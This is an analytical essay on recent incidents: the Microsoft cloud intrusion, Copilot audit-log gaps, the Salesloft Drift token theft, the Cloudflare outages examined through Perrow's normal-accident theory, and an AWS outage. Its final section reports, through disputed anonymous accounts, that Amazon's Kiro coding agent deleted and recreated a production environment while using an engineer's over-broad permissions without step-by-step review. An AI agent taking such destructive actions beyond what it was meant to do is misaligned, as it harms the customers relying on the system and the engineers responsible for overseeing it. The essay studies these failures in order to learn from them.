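The Board found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It judged Microsoft's security culture inadequate and in need of an overhaul, and said the company had given too little priority to security investment and risk management. Its reasons included the chain of avoidable errors, Microsoft's reliance on a customer to detect the attack, and the delay in correcting the September post. It also cited a separate break-in, disclosed in January 2024, by hackers whom the US government links to Russian intelligence. The Board wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a reform plan with dates, and suggested that the company prioritize security work over new cloud features until it had made substantial improvements.

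The Board compared Microsoft with Google, Amazon and Oracle, its competitors in cloud services, and relied on those companies' descriptions of their own controls. Its criticism of the halt to key rotation is better supported, since Microsoft itself supplied the facts. A culture that neglects security could explain why the company left the consumer system unautomated for so long. It explains less about the mail developers, who may have cared about security and still believed that a library from their own company made all the necessary checks.

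### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft updated its libraries to check a key's scope automatically, and then had to get its own teams to use them. In its first progress report, according to TechTarget, the standard libraries covered more than 73% of the tokens Entra issued for Microsoft's own applications. Microsoft reported 90% in April 2025 and more than 94% later. The last few percent matter because a single important application that validated tokens its own way was enough for the 2023 intrusion. The company also moved its signing keys into dedicated security hardware and began rotating them automatically.

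Microsoft also reorganized responsibility for security. By April 2025 it had 14 deputy security chiefs across the company, each of whom had ranked their risks by priority. *Securing our future* (2026), Microsoft's July progress report, adds a central risk register. It also says that the worst failures rarely come from one missing control and more often from several gaps that attackers can combine. A shared register could help with these combined gaps if someone enters the connections between systems as well as the systems.

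The most useful change for customers was wider access to logs. In July 2023, after more than a year of discussions with CISA, Microsoft promised in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* that standard customers would get detailed records of email access and more than 30 other types of log data at no extra cost. The rollout began that September. Microsoft also raised the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days, although premium customers still get a year by default. Some of the newly free records, covering mail and file searches, were off by default, so customers had to know about them and turn them on. A CISA official later told Cybersecurity Dive that the records the State Department had used were now available to a vastly larger group, including all federal agencies.

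### Missing entries in Copilot's logs

Wider access to logs helps only if the logs are complete. In August 2025 Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of Pistachio, disclosed that Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot could leave some file access out of customers' audit logs. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) pointed out that such a gap undermines the credibility of the whole audit system. A customer investigating a leak may take a missing entry as evidence that nobody opened the file.

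The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* reports that Microsoft classed the flaw as "important" and fixed it on August 17. Microsoft did not notify customers. Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures* reports that Korman went public after the company said it would not tell them. heise online's *AI assistant* says Microsoft had known about the problem for months.

The Board had recommended the year before that cloud companies publicly disclose all their flaws, including those that customers need not act on. Microsoft had begun to do this for some, and counts 53 such notices from January 2025 onward. But a logging flaw may still require customers to act after it is repaired, because the repair corrects only future records. A customer who relied on the old records may have to reopen an investigation, and can do so only if someone tells them that entries are missing.

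A similar problem affected the records of agents. Datadog Security Labs, the research group of a company that sells monitoring software, found that some changes to agents' settings in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, left no log entry although Microsoft's documentation said they would. The group found the gaps by changing the settings, waiting a day and searching the log for the entries. It reported four such cases in September 2025 and confirmed in October that Microsoft had fixed them all. Log entries for two of the four later failed to appear consistently again.

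## The 2025 Salesloft Drift breach: an AI chat tool's access across company lines

In August 2025, hackers used stolen tokens to copy customer records from companies that had connected Drift, an AI chat tool, to Salesforce, the software where they kept those records. Drift's tokens were genuine, unlike the forged tokens in the Microsoft intrusion, which a complete check would have rejected. Each company had approved Drift's access, so Salesforce accepted a token from whoever presented it, unless the company had set further limits.

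Nobody has published a full list of the companies that lost data, so the number of victims is less certain than many accounts suggest. Google, whose researchers investigated the thefts, told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organizations. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* counts more than 700 companies as targets, including the identity company Okta, which lost nothing. It also reports that nearly 40 companies, more than 20 of them security vendors, had publicly disclosed that the campaign affected them. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) mentions only "a small number of customers". "Hundreds" is a fair description of the companies exposed, and Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, also uses it.

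### Why Drift held standing tokens

Drift put a chat window on a company's website and helped sales staff follow up with visitors. Salesloft, which makes sales software, bought Drift in 2024. Cloudflare, a network and security company, used Drift so that anyone visiting its site could contact the company. Curry (2025) explains in *Salesloft Drift Supply Chain Incident* that the security company Zscaler used Drift with Salesforce to manage contact details and sales leads.

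Visitors can start a chat at any hour, so Drift needed access to Salesforce even when no employee was at work to log in. An administrator logged in once to authorize the connection, and Drift used OAuth tokens from then on. An access token usually expires soon, but a refresh token lets the software get a new one without another login. This gives the software standing access, which lasts until somebody revokes it. A thief who has both tokens doesn't need the password or second login step that protect an employee's account.

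Salesloft had to store such tokens for every customer that used the connection. Its cloud account therefore gave access to records at many companies, and those customers had little way to inspect how Salesloft protected it. Zscaler's security chief, Sam Curry, told CyberScoop that he did not know how Salesloft stored the tokens, only that the company had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire and probably hundreds of others.

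### From Salesloft's code to its customers' records

Between March and June 2025, intruders had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where companies keep their code. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, they downloaded code, added a guest user and explored the company's systems. They then entered Drift's Amazon cloud account and took customers' tokens. The final summary from Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated for Salesloft, dates the intrusion from March 22 to September 5 but does not explain how the intruders first got in. CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had not explained why the tokens were in that cloud account.

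*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the breach, dates the copying of Salesforce data from August 8 to at least August 18. Google concluded that the thieves mainly wanted passwords and keys that would let them into other systems. At Cloudflare, they got in on August 12, looked around for several days, and on August 17 copied the text of support cases in just over three minutes. They deleted the record of that export, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs.

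Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put passwords or keys in support requests, but some had done so. It found 104 tokens of its own in the stolen text, replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. If a customer had pasted a password for another company's service, Cloudflare could only urge the customer to change it.

On August 20 Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active tokens for the Drift connection. Salesloft posted a notice asking Drift's administrators to reconnect and saying the problem affected only customers who had linked Drift to Salesforce. Both the request and the reassurance were premature, because on August 28 Google confirmed that someone had used tokens for Drift's email connection on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Google advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

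Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5, the day Mandiant's timeline ends. If the intruders were still active until then, customers who had reconnected gave new tokens to a company that had not yet shut the intruders out. No account reports a theft of those new tokens, and Mandiant's end date may mark the shutdown rather than the intruders' last activity.

The affected companies reported losing different data and learning of the theft at different times. *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, an online tracker, lists about 30 of them. Dynatrace, which does not use Salesforce for support cases, lost only business contact details. Salesforce warned HackerOne, BeyondTrust and Rubrik on August 22 and several others, including Cloudflare, the next day. Pantheon learned of the theft on August 28.

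### What each owner could see and revoke

Cloudflare and Zscaler do not say which of their teams adopted Drift. Sales teams were Drift's main users, so the first two rows of this table show a likely but undocumented arrangement.

| Owner | What it could see | What it could revoke or block |
|---|---|---|
| Sales or marketing team, which ran Drift | Drift's settings, with a list of the services connected to it | Each of Drift's connections |
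| Identity team, which ran employee logins | Employees' logins, but Drift's activity only if someone had listed the connection and shared its logs | Employees' accounts, and Drift's token with the Salesforce administrator's help |
| The customer's Salesforce administrator | Drift's connection and logs of its activity | The token, and the network addresses from which it worked |
| Salesloft | Its own systems, and the addresses that Drift's servers used | All Drift's OAuth tokens, but not keys that customers managed themselves |
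| Salesforce | The activity of Drift's tokens at every customer | Drift's tokens, or its connection for all customers |

In Leveson's terms this was an overlap area, because several parties could have stopped the stolen tokens from working. None had reason to until they knew of the theft, and the evidence was divided between companies. Salesloft knew which IP addresses Drift's servers used, and it later told customers and partners to treat any successful connection from other addresses as suspect. Salesforce had the connection logs. Checking those logs against Drift's addresses could have exposed the theft on its first day, much as an alert for mismatched keys could have at Microsoft.

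Salesforce credits its own security teams with detecting the problem, while Salesloft's first notice says that Salesloft detected it. Salesforce's warning to Zscaler described this mismatch of addresses, but it arrived a week after the theft had ended. Curry said that Zscaler revoked its token at once, "even though it didn't really matter by that point". The general revocation on August 20 should already have disabled the token.

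Salesloft also addressed its early warning, on August 20, only to the people who administered Drift. Where they worked in marketing, the security staff could easily have missed it. Cloudflare says it had no indication that day that Salesloft's action might concern it. Elastic, a software company, received no notification of any impact and investigated after the public reports. It found its Salesforce data untouched but one email account exposed through Drift's email connection.

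Some companies had stopped using Drift but not yet closed its access. SpyCloud's *Salesloft Drift Incident* describes SpyCloud as a former customer of Salesloft and Drift, yet it still had a Drift token to shut off when it learned of the breach. Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July for reasons unrelated to security, but deliberately left the token active until the end of August to make sure nothing still depended on it. This was a reasonable precaution, but it carried the same hidden risk as Microsoft's decision to leave old signing keys in place. Secureworks, a security firm owned by Sophos, had removed Drift and all its integrations in April, according to Sophos (2025).

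Salesforce had the most power to cut off access, but using it was disruptive. On August 28 it disabled the Drift connection for everyone and then disabled the connections to all other Salesloft products, although Salesloft had found no malicious activity in those. Sales staff could not synchronize records between the two companies' systems until September 7, when Salesforce restored everything except Drift. Salesloft had less control. Some customers had connected Drift to other services with keys they managed themselves, and Salesloft could only ask them to revoke those keys.

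### Okta's restriction on network addresses

Okta also used Drift with Salesforce. The company reports in *The Salesloft incident* (2025) that the thieves tried a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account and failed because the request came from an address Okta had not authorized.

Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) explains that this protection needed work from three companies. The supplier had to declare which addresses its software used, the platform had to let customers restrict access by address, and the customer had to set up the restriction. Salesloft and Salesforce had done their parts before the attack. Salesforce Ben, a news site for people who work with Salesforce, describes the restriction as a setting in the customer's own account, so other Drift customers could have used it.

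But such restrictions can take "days and weeks" of testing and investigation, Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop. To restrict its employees' access to Salesforce in the same way, Okta had to route them all through a company network. Many of the other programs it uses do not offer the feature.

At Okta, a central security architecture team sets the standards for suppliers, and since late 2023 the company has required a short list of controls from the critical ones. An address restriction blocked these stolen tokens, and customers could have set one up, but the evidence doesn't show that central ownership was the reason Okta was protected. Cloudflare, Zscaler and many of the other victims sell security themselves, and at least some of them probably had a central team that reviewed suppliers. The victims did not say in their accounts who, if anyone, was responsible for this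 setting. Okta may have had a better owner for the control, or just more money and motive to finish a tedious job. Finding out which would require comparing many similar companies with and without a central owner for the setting.

Okta is also describing its own success, and it sells products that provide several of the controls it recommends. Sophos, meanwhile, greatly reduced its risk without restricting IP addresses, because it used Drift but had never connected it directly to Salesforce.

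The restriction blocks a stolen token only when the request comes from an unapproved address, so it would not protect a customer against misuse from Drift's own servers. Bradbury's working theory is that a single automated script hit all the companies at once, and he said the attackers "were not persistent". A more persistent group might have been harder to stop. Okta also recommends tying each token cryptographically to the software that requested it, so that a copied token fails on another machine.

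### How much of the breach was about AI

The thieves took the chatbot's tokens and used them to access Salesforce directly, and none of these accounts describes them tricking the chatbot or giving it instructions. A contact form with the same tokens would have exposed the same records. Salesloft said that its separate AI agents, which research customers and personalize emails, were not affected. From late October 2025, thieves stole and reused tokens from Gainsight, which makes software for managing existing customers, exposing more than 200 organizations, according to Okta. According to Forrester's *The Implications Of Salesloft’s Drift Data Breach*, all integrated online software faces similar risks from suppliers.

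AI tools can still make the problem worse because an assistant often gives better answers when it can read more records, which gives buyers a reason to grant broad access from the start. Cloudflare's Drift token gave access to the text of its support cases, far more than a chat with one visitor would normally require. After the breach, Cloudflare advised companies to give each outside tool only the access it needs and never to let suppliers use administrator accounts.

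Broad access is especially risky when a company relies on the agent's own instructions to limit it. For example, a company might tell its chatbot to discuss a support case only with the customer who opened it. That rule applies in the orchestration layer, where the chatbot decides what to look up, so a thief who presents the chatbot's token directly to Salesforce bypasses it. The company has to set limits in Salesforce to restrict what a stolen token can do.

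AI tools may also spread faster outside central IT. Salesloft's instructions for reconnecting Drift were to open the settings, disconnect, connect again, and log in to Salesforce to approve the access. None of these steps involved an identity team. Much ordinary office software can be connected the same way, but companies are now trying many AI tools at once, and the survey Baron reports found responsibility for agents' access already spread across several teams. The accounts of the Drift breach do not show how often an identity team was unaware of the connection. Zscaler, at least, knew about its token and had a date for retiring it.

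In March 2026 Salesloft announced that it would phase out Drift and refer its customers to 1mind, another AI company. Customers that switch will need to close Drift's old connections after the teams that ran it have moved on to its replacement.

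## The November 2025 Cloudflare outage: a permissions change that stopped the network

On November 18, 2025, Cloudflare, one of the companies that lost data in the Drift breach, stopped delivering much of its customers' web traffic for about three hours. The outage began when its engineers changed the permissions on a database, not with an attack. The side effects of that change crashed the software that carries traffic across Cloudflare's network.

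Cloudflare sits between websites and their visitors. It stores copies of pages, filters out attacks and passes on the remaining requests, so when it fails, people can't reach those websites even if the sites' own servers are working. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely lists ChatGPT, Claude, X, Spotify and Uber among the services that went fully or partly offline. In a detailed report that chief executive Matthew Prince drafted that evening, Cloudflare (2025) called the outage its worst since 2019.

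### From a database permission to a worldwide crash

The failure began in Bot Management, a product that uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a program or a person. The model reads a list of traits, called features, from a file. Bots change their tactics quickly, so Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network.

To build the file, a program queried a database that spreads its tables over many servers. Such queries ran through a shared system account. Cloudflare wanted each one to run under the account of the user who made it, so that it could set limits for each user and stop one bad query from affecting others. This was a sensible reform, but it had an unexpected effect:

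1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers gave users explicit access to the underlying tables, which they could already reach indirectly. Users could now also see descriptions of those tables.
2. The query for the feature file asked for a table's columns without specifying which database it meant. It had always received one set. On servers with the new permissions it also received the columns of the underlying tables, so the list contained duplicates.
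3. The file more than doubled in size and went out to the network. The proxy, the program that every request passes through, reserved memory for at most 200 features. It normally used about 60.
4. The code that checked this limit returned an error. The code that had called it made no provision for an error, so the program stopped and visitors saw error pages.

Doubling 60 features gives only 120, which would have fitted within the 200-feature limit. Cloudflare says the bad file held more than 200 but doesn't give the exact number.

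Only customers on the newest version of the proxy saw those errors. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots also blocked real people.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:20 or 11:28 | First errors (Cloudflare's text gives the earlier time, its timeline the later) |
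| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers route two affected products around the failing proxy |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stop the creation and distribution of new files |
| 14:30 | Main recovery, after a good file reaches the whole network |
| 17:06 | Full recovery |

*Cloudflare outage analysis* (2025), by ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet services from outside, puts the first failures at about 11:30. Cloudflare later said the outage lasted roughly two hours and ten minutes, which doesn't match its own timeline.

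### Why the engineers suspected an attack

Cloudflare was introducing the new permissions gradually, a few servers at a time. The query produced a bad file when it ran on an updated server and a good one otherwise, so the network repeatedly failed and recovered. Internal faults rarely behave like this, and Cloudflare had recently faced very large attacks from a network of hijacked devices called Aisuru, so its staff thought another attack might have begun.

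Then, by coincidence, Cloudflare's status page went down too. The company hosts that page elsewhere so that it will survive an outage, and some staff concluded that an attacker was targeting both the page and the network. Engineers also spent time on Workers KV, a data storage service whose slow responses were the earliest visible symptom, before they traced the problem to the proxy it relied on.

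A gradual rollout normally makes a fault easier to find because only the updated machines show it. In this outage, the updated machines were databases, but the failures appeared in proxies worldwide. Updating the databases gradually made the failures intermittent but did not contain them.

Gergely thinks Cloudflare could have saved an hour or two by logging the error where it arose and setting an alert for a sudden rise in such errors. Surfing Complexity's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* (2025), by the reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein, gives more weight to the novelty of the failure, since experienced engineers diagnose quickly by recognizing familiar patterns. The two explanations are compatible. The crash left a message identifying the faulty kind of call, but the engineers were mostly looking elsewhere at first.

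The program making the files went on producing bad ones until engineers intervened. It apparently got no automatic signal that the machines reading them were crashing, or at least none that stopped it. Entropic Thoughts' *Questions for Cloudflare* makes a related criticism, in terms close to Leveson's, that Cloudflare's account and proposed fixes contain many ways to send commands and very few to get feedback.

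### The login and access products that failed

Turnstile, Cloudflare's tool for checking that a visitor is human, stopped loading. Cloudflare used Turnstile on the login page of its own dashboard, so most customers who were not already logged in could not change their settings, including any that might have routed traffic away from Cloudflare. Logins failed from 11:30 to 13:10, and again from 14:40 to 15:30, when a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the dashboard.

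Cloudflare Access, which companies use to check employees' identities before admitting them to internal applications, rejected most new logins until engineers bypassed the proxy at 13:05, though people with open sessions could continue. Every failed login ended at an error page, so nobody entered an application without a completed check. This was the safer way for an identity product to fail. Microsoft's mail servers, by contrast, had kept working and admitted intruders.

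Cloudflare's security controls also kept its own engineers from some of the tools they needed, and other internal systems were down because they depended on the network under repair. SINTEF's *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations* describes a similar problem during a gas blowout on the Norwegian oil platform Snorre A. The crew needed the main power supply to run the pumps that would control the well, but it was off to avoid igniting the gas.

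Some customers may have created new risks while working around the outage. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for them to ask afterward, including who had approved emergency routing changes and whether anyone planned to undo them.

### What is known about the teams

Cloudflare's report describes the systems involved but doesn't identify who changed the permissions, wrote the query, set the limit or maintained the proxy. It also doesn't say whether anyone warned the Bot Management engineers about the database change. Different teams were probably responsible for these tasks, but the idea that the November failure passed between teams is an inference. Cloudflare has said elsewhere that each service has an owning team, and *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) mentions the team responsible for one system.

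The mismatch between the components is much better documented. The database returned accurate results, but the query's author had assumed they would cover only one database. The proxy's programmers had assumed that a file made inside the company would be valid. One of Cloudflare's first promises afterward was to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks data from users. A single team could have made both assumptions, though one person could then have noticed the conflict more easily.

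### Perrow's two dimensions

Charles Perrow's theory began in 1979, when he was asked for a paper on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where small failures had combined to damage a reactor (Perrow, *Getting to Catastrophe*, 2012). His *Normal Accidents* (1984) explains such accidents by two properties of a system, which he treated as separate.

Interactive complexity concerns how a system's parts affect each other. In a linear interaction, one step leads to the next in an expected order, or at least where people can see it. In a complex interaction, parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, and operators may not be able to see or understand them. One of Perrow's examples, reprinted in How We Learn Reading Room's *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), is a tanker that scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be beside the pump room.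 Oil seeped through that room into the hot engine room, evaporated and exploded. The crew sprayed water on the fire, which spread the oil. Nobody had designed a connection between the hull and the engine room, but they were close enough for oil to pass between them.

Complex and linear systems differ in degree, since even the most complex systems consist mainly of linear interactions. The difference also has little to do with size or advanced technology. Perrow counted universities as complex and fighter plane production as linear.

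A tightly coupled system leaves little room to recover. Processes can't wait, steps must happen in a fixed order, only one method will work, and there is little slack in supplies or staff. Designers have to build in any buffers or substitutes beforehand. In a loosely coupled system, people can pause, change the order or improvise.

Combining the two properties gives a grid with four cells. Perrow also used it to ask who should be in charge when something goes wrong:

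| | Mostly linear interactions | Many complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams: central command works well | Nuclear plants: the system needs both central command and local judgment |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing: either works | Universities: local judgment works well |

The top right cell contains Perrow's dilemma. The people closest to a puzzling failure need freedom to investigate and try things. But if the failure spreads within seconds, they have no time for that, and an improvised repair in one place may do damage in another, so everyone has to follow a plan set in advance from the center. Perrow thought an organization could not do both well.

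He concluded that accidents in such systems are "normal", meaning inevitable rather than frequent: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." Extra safeguards would not solve the problem, because each one adds parts that can interact. He thought society should consider giving up any such system that could also cause a catastrophe and that its designers could not divide into modules that fail separately.

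Dulac and colleagues argue that the dimensions are not fully separate. In their view, tight links between parts themselves cause unexpected interactions, since a change in one part quickly alters the state of many others.

### Where the outage belongs on the grid

Cloudflare's network belongs in the top right cell, although the evidence for tight coupling is stronger than the evidence for complexity. The feature file went to every machine without a trial on a few of them. A proxy that received a bad file had no older copy to fall back on, and requests had no other route. The delay between the permissions change and the first errors doesn't show much slack, because no bad file had reached customers' traffic yet. Tight coupling also helped the repair. Engineers stopped the bad files at 14:24, and a good one had reached the network six minutes later.

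One could blame the outage on complexity, because a database permission has no obvious connection to whether someone can open Spotify. A query that nobody had edited that day linked the two, and the engineers responding to the failure took about two hours to find the link.

However, every step was simple, and a programmer who had compared the query with the limit could have predicted the crash. Meyer (2025), in *CloudFlare outage*, blames the software industry's technical choices and asks where the contracts were, meaning explicit statements of what each piece of code requires and guarantees. Checking the file's size before release would have prevented the outage, which is a good reason to doubt that it was inevitable. That doesn't make the interaction linear, because Perrow's distinction depends on what the people running a system expect and can see, and the connection between the query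 and the limit was plain only in hindsight.

The outage is a borderline case by Perrow's later standard. In 2012 he reserved the term "normal accident" for systems where everyone tries very hard to be safe and two or more failures still interact unexpectedly. He excluded Chernobyl and Fukushima, which he blamed on management. Cloudflare had no known warning of this fault. However, it released new software in monitored stages but sent out configuration (the settings and data that the software reads) all at once, and its managers could have questioned that difference before November.

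### The December outage

On December 5, less than three weeks later, Cloudflare failed again. Errors affected customers who accounted for about 28% of its web traffic, from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC. Cloudflare (2025) explained that its engineers were trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. To do so, they increased how much of each request the proxy held in memory for inspection from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, rolling out the change gradually. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. The engineers didn't need the tool at the time, so they turned it off using a system that sends changes to every server within seconds.

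Staff turned it off with a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule. They followed the written procedure and had used the switch safely before, but never on a rule whose action was to run other rules. The proxy skipped the rule as intended, then tried to read the results the rule would have produced and returned an error because there were none. The bug had been in the code for years, but only in the older proxy, the version that had kept serving traffic in November.

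Cloudflare's recovery plan, *Code Orange* (2025), says that the two outages "followed a similar pattern" because in both a configuration change reached the whole network almost at once. The outages were alike in this tight coupling, but their interactions and diagnosis had little in common. In December the errors were steady and began within a minute of a change that the engineers had just made, which they reversed in less than half an hour. The same tightly coupled network was baffling only in November, which supports Perrow's decision to treat coupling and interactions separately.

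Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) warns against concluding from two outages so close together that Cloudflare was getting worse. If 12 plane crashes fell at random over a year, the chance of exactly one in each month would be about 1 in 18,600, so clusters are normal. Both outages involved the same method of deployment, which is better evidence of a common weakness than their dates. Cloudflare had identified that weakness before December and had begun to fix it but had not finished.

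### The reply from high-reliability researchers

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others answered Perrow by studying organizations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attributed the low accident rates to habits including a constant concern with failure, reluctance to accept simple explanations, and close attention to daily operations. They also thought an organization could escape Perrow's dilemma by training everyone in the same responses and then trusting people on the spot to act, while keeping a clear chain of command. On an aircraft carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

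Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that the sailor can decide in only one direction, toward a state that is nearly always safe. A pilot who abandons a landing at a busy airport, however, may cross the path of a plane taking off from another runway. Cloudflare's outages also differed in whether the step meant to be safe really was. Going back to the previous feature file in November was safe, and the company could have let any on-call engineer do it. The kill switch in December was also supposed to be a safe way to stop something, but using it caused the outage.

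They also argue that the organizations in these studies were loosely coupled. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. If the organizations were loosely coupled, their safety is consistent with Perrow's theory. The researchers also chose organizations for their good records, so they could not tell whether the habits they observed had produced those records. The people they described knew almost everything about a stable technology, whereas Cloudflare releases software several times a day and was replacing its proxy when the November outage occurred.

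### Can anyone test the theory?

Leveson and colleagues are almost as critical of Perrow. They say he defined his terms vaguely and gave each industry a single place on the grid, although two plants in the same industry can have very different designs. Nuclear weapons and airliners are in the most dangerous cell, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Mining is lower on the grid but has a long history of deaths.

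Perrow could reply that he never predicted how often accidents would happen, but that makes his theory harder to test, because a long safe record can't count against a claim that an accident will happen eventually. He also admitted in a footnote that he might have judged some systems to be complex and tightly coupled partly because he already knew they had had accidents, and he saw no way to avoid this "possible circularity". Anyone who places Cloudflare on the grid after its outage faces the same problem. Hopkins adds in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents and appears to be wrong in some crucial respects.

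The dispute has not been settled. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, finds that its core arguments have hardly changed over the years. Leveson and colleagues make the most practical suggestion, which is to measure coupling in a particular design instead of rating whole industries. Cloudflare could have done this before the November outage by timing how fast a configuration change reached the whole network and counting the checks it had to pass. Complexity is harder to measure in advance because it consists largely of connections nobody has noticed.

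### Cloudflare's remedies

Cloudflare made the recovery plan its top priority and reported in May 2026 that it had finished. According to its *Code Orange* update, products that handle customers' traffic now receive most configuration changes in stages, and the system automatically reverses a change if errors rise. Software that receives a file it can't read keeps using the last good one. The company set up emergency access to 18 important internal services and practiced using it with more than 200 staff. It also wrote mandatory coding rules, which AI tools check, and says the rules would have blocked the faulty code behind both outages.

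Most of these measures loosen the coupling, as Perrow recommended, and don't require anyone to foresee the next strange interaction. Staged release would probably have limited both outages to a small share of customers. The coding rules are less convincing as a general protection because Cloudflare wrote them after it knew which mistakes to forbid.

The repair work caused another outage on February 20, 2026. As Tuber and Trumic explain, engineers were automating the risky manual task of removing blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. The new program queried another system for the blocks awaiting deletion but left a value blank, so the system returned every customer's blocks and the program began deleting them all. It had withdrawn about 1,100, a quarter of the total, when an engineer shut it down. Full recovery came about five hours after the first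 failures. Perrow had warned that safety measures can create new kinds of accident, as this one did. But the program worked through the list step by step, so the engineer had time to save the other three-quarters.

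## The December 2025 AWS outage: an agent working under an engineer's permissions

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, what they are spending, stopped working in one region. An AWS engineer had been using Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make changes. The outage was far smaller than Cloudflare's, but the agent itself may have caused it, whereas the Drift thieves took a chatbot's tokens and bypassed the chatbot.

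### Two accounts of the outage

The *Financial Times* broke the story in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the newspaper's report. It says that engineers let Kiro make certain changes and that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the setup in which the service ran. Amazon published a reply the next day, blaming "user error" and denying that AI was the cause.

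| | The newspaper's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Extent | A customer-facing system | One service, Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions |
| Cause | Kiro chose to delete and recreate an environment | A misconfigured role, which could have caused the same problem with any tool or by hand |
| Second person's approval | Normally required, but not in this case | Mandatory for production access since the outage |
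| Other incidents | At least one more, involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer | The claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false" |

These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. A cost-reporting tool could be down for 13 hours in one region without much harm, and Amazon says no customer contacted it about the interruption. AWS told The Decoder that the outage was in one of its two regions in mainland China. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment, a live system that customers use.

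Whether there was a second outage is harder to settle. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper of "at least two production outages", both small. Amazon publicly denied that a second event "impacted AWS", but The Decoder also reports a narrower denial, that the incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". In its emailed statement, AWS referred to safeguards it introduced "following these events", in the plural. Something may have gone wrong in an internal system that Amazon doesn't count as part of AWS, or the plural may just be loose wording.

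Neither account is easy to check. The newspaper's four sources are anonymous, though some worked at Amazon. Amazon has the full record but also sells Kiro, and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* says the company's leaders had set a goal for 80% of staff to use it every week. The newspaper reported that an internal review exists, but Amazon has not published it. The Stack notes that only about one AWS incident a year gets a full public review.

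Amazon and the newspaper agree on some facts. Amazon told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected", which fits the newspaper's report that the tool had its operator's permissions. Amazon called the use of AI tools a "coincidence", so it accepts that they were involved. It also says it began requiring peer review for production access after the outage.

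### How an agent inherits an engineer's permissions

On AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. An engineer who takes on a role receives temporary credentials, which programs on the engineer's computer can also use. If a coding agent uses them, AWS receives an ordinary request from the engineer's role. The agent has no credentials of its own, unlike Drift, which had standing tokens. The *Financial Times* reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions.

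Companies often give engineers roles with more permissions than their daily work requires, because nobody wants to request access during an emergency. They can take this risk because the role is only one of the safeguards. An experienced engineer usually knows which systems customers are using and hesitates before deleting one. A colleague may have to approve the change, or may at least ask about it. These safeguards are not part of the role, so an agent that uses it gets all the permissions without the knowledge and habits that made them acceptable.

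An agent also separates the decision to do a job from the decision about how to do it. In a speech quoted in *Trust and security top of mind* (Kelly, 2026), AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said that agents are flexible because they are "instructed with intentions and goals". Engineers who type the commands themselves have to choose to delete something, but an engineer who asks an agent to fix a fault has approved the goal and may not have considered that the fix could involve a deletion.

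Kiro's authorization prompt or a peer review could have caught this. Kiro asks its user for authorization before taking any action, unless the user changes that setting, while peer review requires a second person to agree. The prompt protects users from unexpected actions by the agent, but it depends on the judgment of the person who wanted the job done and may be in a hurry. It also becomes less effective with use, since someone who has approved thirty harmless steps is unlikely to read the next one closely.

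Amazon has said that Kiro requests authorization by default, but no published account explains whether it did so in this case. The engineer may have turned the request off or approved it. The senior employee said that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention" and called the outages "entirely foreseeable", which suggests that nobody was checking each step.

Weak checking is common elsewhere. In a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers cited by TechTarget, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it to a project. SonarSource sells a code-checking tool, and the survey covered code rather than commands to a live system. James Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told TechTarget that developers under pressure to deliver faster give the AI "a bit too much latitude".

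### How each layer could look correct

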